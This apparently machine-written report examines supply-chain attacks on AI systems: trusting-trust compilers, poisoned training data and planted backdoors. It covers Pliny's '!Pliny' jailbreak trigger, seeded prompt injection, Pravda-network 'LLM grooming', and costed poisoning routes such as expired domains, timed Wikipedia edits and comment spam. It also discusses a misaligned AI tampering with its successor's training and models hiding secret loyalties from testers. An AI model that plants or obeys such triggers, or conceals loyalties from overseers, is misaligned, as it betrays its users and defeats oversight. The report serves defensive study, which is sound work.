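# Supply-chain compromise of AI systems: tampering with data, code, models and chips during development

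## How an AI model is built and where its parts come from

The AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI model or system. The outside material in conventional software is usually code. AI developers also take in text from the web, models trained by other companies, rented computers and specialised chips. A supply-chain compromise is a change to any part of the chain that the part's user neither authorised nor knows about. An incidental weakness is a flaw that nobody planted, such as a bug in a library or unwanted material in a dataset. It can cause the same harm as an attack or give an attacker a way in.

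A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to predict what text comes next. Training sets the weights automatically. The computer takes a training example, at its simplest a passage of text, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, programming skill and patterns of behavior. Anyone who can influence the training examples can therefore influence the model without changing its program.

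The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides the AI supply chain into six components and lists risks and protections for each. It released this guidance with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency.

| Component | What it covers | Risks in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training sets and knowledge bases | Poor quality or bias; malicious changes; exposure of private training data |
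| Models | Ready-trained models from other suppliers | Harmful code in the model's file; altered weights; malware hidden among the weights |
| Software | Frameworks, libraries and tools | Vulnerable libraries; malicious packages whose names resemble genuine ones |
| Infrastructure | The computing and network environment | New machine-to-machine protocols that complicate the network |
| Hardware | Graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerator chips | Extra points of attack in drivers and firmware |
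| Third-party services | Anything from cloud storage to a wholly outsourced AI system | The provider's own suppliers and security incidents; resources shared with other customers |

Several of these risks involve theft or breakdown rather than tampering. Information security separates confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each. An outsider who steals a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and one who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Planting a backdoor in a model breaches integrity, which means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost a company money immediately, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee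 and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. Theft leaves the owner's model working as before, whereas after tampering the owner keeps trusting a model that is no longer trustworthy.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour (the payload) that a model shows only when it receives a particular input (the trigger). Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces subtle security flaws when it detects naming styles specific to US federal contractors, and otherwise writes ordinary code. Researchers who plant backdoors in experiments report an attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears. One way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns.

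### One model from web text to release

Leading AI companies disclose little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, so its work shows where outside parts enter the process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose larger version has 32 billion weights.

Its raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developers used 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to such an archive, and its operators could alter it. The institute added academic PDFs that its own crawler had gathered, code from the public site GitHub, and smaller collections of mathematics and encyclopedia articles. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% PDFs and 6.9% GitHub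 code.

Filtering discards most of the crawled text. Simple rules against spam, adult content, repetition and text in other languages cut the web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Some of the filters came from outside the project. An existing fastText classifier identified each page's language, and two of Google's Gemma 3 models screened the PDFs for personal information. The developers trained their own quality classifier, but its examples of good text came partly from public collections of chatbot conversations. They used this classifier to exclude bad pages and also repeated the web text it scored highest up to seven times in the training mix. Someone who altered the classifier, or worked out what kind of text it scores highly, would have some influence over which text appears most often in training.

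Pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk text, then took about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The institute used its own training program, which relies on PyTorch, an open-source framework. PyTorch is therefore a dependency, a software package that another program needs and usually installs automatically. Dependencies have their own dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces them for a typical set of 48 open-source projects, enough to take an AI system from data collection to daily use. The 48 projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led in turn to 11,508 packages. In total, this came to about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines arriving indirectly for every line in the chosen projects. The set is a constructed example, so it indicates scale but does not measure any one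 company's exposure. Anyone who steals a package maintainer's password may reach every machine that installs the next update.

After pretraining, the developers trained the model in two shorter stages. The first stage used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the second used 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Other companies' models had generated part of this text, including reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. The developers ran the first stage twice, separately, and merged the resulting weights.

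Post-training turns the result into an assistant, and this is the stage where Olmo 3 relies most on other models. In supervised fine-tuning, it was trained to imitate worked answers to about 2.25 million prompts. QwQ-32B and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generated many of those answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests to check the ones containing code. Next came preference tuning on pairs of answers, in which a large Qwen 3 model from Alibaba supplied the better answer and a very small one the worse. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model attempted roughly 100,000 problems, and training reinforced responses that a checking program or a judging model scored well. Ettinger and colleagues also filtered the reasoning taken from other models to remove Chinese political values, a precaution that makes sense only if a model can pick up such values from another model's outputs.

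An attacker can therefore compromise post-training in several ways. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three routes: the fine-tuning data, a base model that already carries a backdoor, and the web pages or tool outputs that a teacher agent reads while it produces demonstrations. The third route doesn't require the attacker to alter a dataset directly. Where a developer hires people to write or rank answers, an attacker could also go through those people or the platform they work on. The sequence of stages is still current, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for an open model trained on AMD's processors.

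Developers package the weights in files that others can load, often through Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Before the model is used, someone may convert the files to another format or quantize them, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. This produces a new file under the old name, and its users depend on both the original developer and whoever made the new file.

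Serving means running the model for its users. A serving program such as vLLM loads the weights, usually on a cloud provider's machines, and other software adds instructions, retrieves documents and filters the output. The cloud provider's staff and the suppliers of drivers and firmware have some access at this stage. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a changed routing rule in a configuration file can send users to a different model while the original model's files stay intact.

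### Thompson's compiler

People worried that a trusted tool might corrupt what it produces long before language models existed. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the processor runs and which people can read only with great difficulty. The obvious way to check a program is to read its source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how that check can fail completely.

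He began with the fact that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra text.

He then pointed out that a compiler written in its own language can contain information that its source code doesn't. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to read the symbol `\v` as a vertical tab, character number 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result, and can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The definition is now circular, but it works because the installed binary already contains the number and copies it into each new version it compiles.

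The attack combines these two facts. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces when compiling it. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both additions from the source. From then on, the clean compiler source produced a compromised compiler, and the clean login source produced a login program that let him in, so reading either source would not reveal the attack.

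Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

Thompson's attack was real, and its code, from about 1975, was only 99 lines plus a short script. The programmer Russ Cox obtained the original code from Thompson and published an annotated run of it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). One group at Bell Labs copied the altered compiler and noticed something wrong only because a bug made the program grow as it recompiled itself.

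*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a remedy that Wheeler set out only in 2005 and proved formally in 2009. In the simplest case, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the source accurately describes the binary. The compiler may still be malicious, but any malicious code must then be visible in the source. The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

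### Behaviour that has no source code

A trained model has no such source to return to. People cannot read its weights, just as they cannot read Thompson's binary, but no programmer wrote the behaviour the weights encode. Banerjee and Aarne give this as the main reason tampering may be harder to deal with in AI than in ordinary software. A security tool can flag a modified line of code, whereas a poisoned training example becomes part of the model's learned behaviour. The training data is the closest equivalent to source code, but it is a poor substitute. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining mix, assuming three-quarters of a word per token, and still could not deduce from the text how the model would respond to a given prompt. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) adapts Thompson's attack to coding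 agents that write their own successors.

Standard software defences rely on assumptions that do not hold for model weights. Cesarano and Monperrus give several reasons, the most basic being that training is non-deterministic. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the parts of a GPU do not finish their work in the same order every time. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights, and a tester learns nothing from Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison. A hash (a short fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed) still confirms that a download matches what the developer released, but not how the weights were produced. An attacker who controls the training machines could even obtain a valid attestation (a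 signed statement that a given process ran on given inputs) for a model with a backdoor.

Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently" non-reproducible, which may be too strong, since engineers can suppress much of the variation if they accept slower training. But reproducibility would help less than it does with compilers. Repeating a training run exactly would expose someone who had interfered with the original run, but if the training data was poisoned, the repeat would produce the same backdoor.

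Behavioural coupling is another difficulty, because the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no file records. Ordinary software packages declare which versions of other packages they need, and an installer enforces the declaration. An adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model for some task, works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. A search index works only with the model that produced its entries, and a prompt is tailored to the behaviour of a particular model. Changing one part may make the others go wrong with no error message, and when the change happens at an outside provider, the customer may be unable to reverse it. Behaviour can also shift considerably between versions. On one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions three months apart. A deliberate change could go unnoticed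 among ordinary shifts like this.

A model can also have more than one line of descent. Established systems for recording provenance (where a component came from and what happened to it) are built on the assumption that each product has only one, and that anyone can recompute the product from its inputs. A model trained on the answers of another model, its teacher, descends from that teacher as well as from its own data, and a merged model descends from every model in the merger. Olmo 3 has both kinds of ancestry, and some of its teachers come from companies that have not published their training data. To find the source of a planted behaviour in such a model, an investigator would have to search every line of descent.

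Tracing a bad component forward to everything built with it is no easier. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them all.

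## Sabotage, planted behaviour and accident

A model may be faulty because of tampering or by accident. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of tampering by their effect on the model. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes it act for the attacker, which works only if the model remains good enough that people keep using it. An accidental weakness can look like either kind of tampering.

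You can't always tell the kind of tampering from its effect. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking on the battlefield, and then fails to fire. They class this as a backdoor, and therefore as subversion, although the loss of an ability sounds like sabotage. Their classification makes sense because the drone fails only where failure helps whoever chose the marking.

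It is harder to establish whether there was an attacker at all, because testing a model shows what it does but not why. If a coding assistant writes insecure code whenever a project uses a certain library, someone may have poisoned its training data, or the library's own tutorials may be full of bad examples. The weights could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out where the examples came from and why somebody published them. If the cause was bad tutorials, correcting them is enough, but an attacker may have done other damage that nobody has found yet.

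Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is fairly easy to notice because developers routinely measure their models' performance. They also think it is unlikely until AI becomes central to weapons or their development. In a shorter post, Banerjee gives two precedents from Iran's nuclear programme. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed weapon designs to Iran, and Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the US and Israel, wrecked centrifuges while displaying normal readings to their operators. Stuxnet also shows that monitoring can fail. Banerjee concedes that tampering might harm a model's real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a visible drop in scores may not reveal its cause.

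### Three kinds of subversion

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. A slanted model could do a lot of harm if every government employee relied on it. But the slant would show up in many kinds of conversation, so evaluators could find it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, because a slant is hard to trace to particular documents among trillions of tokens, and later training tends to suppress its obvious forms and leave subtle ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

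They rank backdoors higher because backdoors are already feasible and can stay dormant throughout testing. Banerjee is less sure how dangerous backdoors are, and points to a trade-off between reach and concealment. A backdoor that activated in every American codebase would affect many people, but testers would probably trigger it before release. It would be easier to hide if it activated only on an obscure string such as "var_47", but then it would affect only code containing that string. An attacker might partly avoid the trade-off by requiring two conditions, or by using a narrow trigger against a few chosen targets. Narrow triggers also become more dangerous as models improve, since one person who knew the trigger could have a very capable model with no safeguards.

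Banerjee and Aarne give their highest ranking to secret loyalties, in which a model covertly works for someone's interests across many situations. These loyalties need no trigger, and a model that schemes may conceal its loyalty from testers. Banerjee adds that it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this, so their ranking reflects long-term severity. Someone concerned mainly with present systems might well put backdoors first. They distinguish backdoors from secret loyalties by what the model can do, not by the method of attack, so the same poisoned data might produce a backdoor in a weak model and a secret loyalty in a stronger one.

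### Who might tamper with a model

Banerjee and Aarne name four threat actors. One is a misaligned AI agent, meaning a system that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might tamper with its successor's training to preserve those goals.

| Threat actor | Possible motives | Limits and deterrents | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Military advantage, theft of technology, damage to infrastructure | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if identified | Most likely to carry out an attack |
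| Insiders | Ideology, a personal grievance, recruitment by a foreign intelligence service | Criminal prosecution and civil liability | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Preserving or advancing their own goals | Insufficient ability when the assessment appeared | Possible in the near future |
| Terrorist organisations | Political influence, damage to military systems | Small budgets, limited skill, retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |

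They leave criminals out because tampering with a model pays badly compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. They consider one money-making scheme, in which an attacker makes a model too optimistic about certain shares and buys them before the model's users do. But the attacker could not predict how far traders would follow the model, and regulators watch for unusual trading. This reasoning applies only to the model itself, because a thief who wants passwords has an obvious reason to tamper with the software packages around it.

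The list also has no obvious place for the security researcher who, acting alone, carried out the one real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

### Pliny's jailbreaks in Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1

That researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. According to Banerjee, typing just "!Pliny" was enough to make xAI's Grok 4 drop its safeguards. xAI had trained the model on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were widespread, and the model had apparently learned to associate the name with unrestricted answers.

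Grok 4's behaviour had a trigger and a payload, so it was a backdoor. But Banerjee calls it inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public code repositories. Pliny wrote the jailbreaks openly, to defeat the safeguards of existing models, and xAI collected them. On this account the backdoor was an incidental weakness, though anyone who learned the trigger could exploit it as if an attacker had planted it. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Grok can also search X while it answers, and Banerjee cites no test that rules out search as the cause.

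The case of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is less clear. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" it by placing malicious text in public repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), describes a prompt that asked R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself, which R1 did. Figueroa and Pliny say that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and solely because DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They add that a participant in online discussions predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, which fits the timing.

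Elsewhere in the same post, however, they make the weaker claim that such models must have been "trained on or partially informed by" the collection. They infer from the prompt's success that DeepSeek collected the text, and they report no controlled test. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a researcher could have run the model on an isolated machine and compared the prompt with a version that named an invented person. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt, because R1 might have learned about Pliny's methods from ordinary articles and imitated them when asked.

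Pliny did claim to have deliberately planted text that reached another model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, by a different route. The Stack quotes Pliny's boast that the model's search tool had fetched instructions Pliny had "seeded into the internet months ago". Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while working. He said it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same repositories. Switching off the search tool stops this kind of injection. It doesn't remove poisoning that has changed the weights, because the altered weights are in every copy of the model.

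The R1 case is therefore weak evidence of a successful poisoning attack. The people who wrote the text say it acted through training, and it may well have, but nobody has shown that it did. The claim that Pliny set out to poison R1 also conflicts with what Banerjee wrote about the lack of evidence for secret poisoning.

### Russia's Pravda network

There is little doubt about who is behind the Pravda network's text, but people disagree about whether it works. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network appeared to target chatbots more than people, as Axios reported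 in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The tactic of trying to fill the web with text that large language models will repeat is now called LLM grooming. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

Accounts differ on how this happens. NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza (2025), wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests the pages they look up while answering. The Alliance for Securing Democracy went further and said the text ends up in training data.

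Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, propose data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to four instances each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to back a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda treated the claim as unverified or as disinformation, although about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

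The choice of prompts matters more than the averages. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure stories that had appeared on Pravda sites, and three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. NewsGuard's prompts and the obscure ones accounted for all 34 citations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda would have turned up across all kinds of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

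The study by Alyukov and colleagues is small and covers one day's answers, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at data voids. The two explanations also overlap. A void yields propaganda only if someone has published propaganda on that subject, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is some evidence about the operators' strategy, but weaker evidence about whether flooding the web works.

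The results are stronger evidence against the claim about training. The chatbots were connected to search engines, and the pattern is what we would expect if Pravda's text reached them that way. Banerjee also found no good evidence that the text had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. The network looks like an attempt at ideological subversion, but nobody has shown that it has altered a model.

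### The Pentagon and Anthropic

"Supply-chain risk" is also a legal category in the United States, and in 2026 the government applied it to Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two, and in early March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

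10 U.S.C. § 3252 defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system to spy on it or impair it. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which dates from 2018, is broader because it covers acts by "any person".

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms would give it an "operational veto" over the military. He wrote that the department would be running a black box that was controlled by a hostile party and could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

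Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. Once it has supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. Updating it requires training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government offered no evidence to rebut this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the department then changed its argument, and that its "true concern" became the company's power to modify each new version before deployment. The new argument is stronger, because a developer could plant a backdoor during training that the buyer's tests might never trigger. But it applies to every company that sells AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than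 any other black-box model.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the § 3252 designation. She wrote that the statute is directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding ...". She found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's conduct weakened its case, because Hegseth had threatened days before the designation to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and Michael told the company the day after it that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

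The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the 2018 law and reached the opposite result, two to one, on 25 September. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk the law covers. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin's order describes one set of refusals, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

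Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not extend to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The broader wording of the 2018 law may partly explain why the courts disagreed, but Henderson applied the same wording and reached a conclusion close to Lin's.

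Both rulings remain in effect because they concern different statutes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

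An openly stated policy is not a compromise, because nothing about it is hidden from the user. The department knew of both restrictions and had used Claude under them since March 2025. A refusal at the wrong moment could still do serious harm, but that risk comes with relying on any supplier whose priorities differ from the customer's, and the department was free to choose another.

The statutes, however, deal with the risk of future acts. The government needed grounds for thinking that Anthropic, having announced its restrictions, would later add hidden ones, but it did not have to prove that Anthropic had already tampered with anything. Anthropic's openness is evidence against hidden restrictions, though not conclusive, since a developer could publish one set of restrictions and train in another. If a developer secretly trained its model to help poorly with certain military tasks while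 appearing to try, that would be subversion, even though the model was its own.

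## How poisoned text reaches a training set

To succeed, a poisoning attack must get text into a training set, and that text must then change the model. The disputes over Pliny's jailbreaks and the Pravda network were partly about whether the first step had happened. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a very large literature had studied the second step by assuming that the attacker could already edit the data. They asked how an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get chosen examples into a particular dataset.

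Ordinary security measures don't help much, because the attacker can publish poisoned text for the developer to collect, without breaking into anything. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) lists poisoning among the few risks to AI data that access controls and encryption do not address, and says that developers have to filter the data itself.

### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their compilers from distributing copies of the images. LAION-400M, for instance, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. A picture can therefore change between the day the compilers list it and the day someone trains a model on it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this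 gap split-view poisoning.

The attacker's simplest option is to buy the site. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can register it and serve any image at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and later priced the ones for sale. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a test on their own machines, replacing 1,000 images was often enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture. Older datasets have more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because some registrations had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile.

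Buying a domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset's images from it. To test this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains. Even so, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

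To check whether anyone had already done this, they also searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only match was a domain speculator whose site returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of the millions of domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small attack.

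The remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now do this. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, img2dataset, but it runs only if the user turns it on. Users have a good reason to leave it off, because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures, which changes the hashes. Of CC3M's original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Checking hashes would therefore discard more than half of the usable images to exclude an attack that nobody has yet seen. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep most of those images, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

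Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them, and that three more had appeared without hashes since the team first released its findings.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes, rather than from the live site. A malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there after someone has corrected the article. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably never reach a training set. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can make the edit just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

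In 2022, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at nearly the same speed each time. Using earlier snapshots and the public record of edits, the researchers could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They then examined 18 months of edits and found that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. An attacker would need to edit early enough to make the snapshot but late enough that the edit was unlikely to be reverted first. The researchers estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and in most it was higher than in English.

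Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users. In practice, nobody could poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia this way. Someone targeting a few dozen obscure articles would have a much better chance, especially if they repeated their edits whenever they were reverted.

The researchers proposed that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect about 90% of them from a one-off edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but its later changes had other purposes. It dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org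 and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on the foundation's public task tracker. Wikimedia introduced the new system so that it could guarantee a level of service, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025).

An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. The new files come with hashes (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025), but hashes don't protect against bad edits already in the file. The old system still produces the standard file of article text, and none of these task pages contains a plan for random ordering or a delay for review.

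### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, which has no fixed list of addresses that an attacker could buy and no editors to undo vandalism. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone could plant text across Common Crawl by using a program to post comments on other people's websites. The attacker in this study does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems.

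They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in the finished dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(comment captured) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To estimate the second, they replaced real comments in their saved copies with short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to extract plain text from web pages. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The researchers then applied Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

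Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%. Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as the attacker's target because researchers had planted backdoors with that many in an earlier experiment. The attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
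| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| The page passes general rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The general rules reject pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are an unsuitable length, or have odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. The English filter requires a small classifier to put the probability that a page is in English above 65%, and the page must contain at least two very common English words. The quality filter scores each page and compares the score with a threshold that depends on the page's topic. Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate documents, but this made no difference, presumably because two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

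All of these filters evaluate the page as a whole, so a short comment barely affects the result. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to help them pass the filters, the survival rate did not rise significantly. The quality filter also does not check facts. A comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a score far above the threshold.

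The attack might take less work than the figure of 190,000 suggests, because that figure counts every page the attacker looks at, and most have nowhere to comment. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Dolma 3's filters are public, so an attacker could also run them in advance and post only on pages likely to pass, which might reduce that to several hundred. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from this kind of knowledge.

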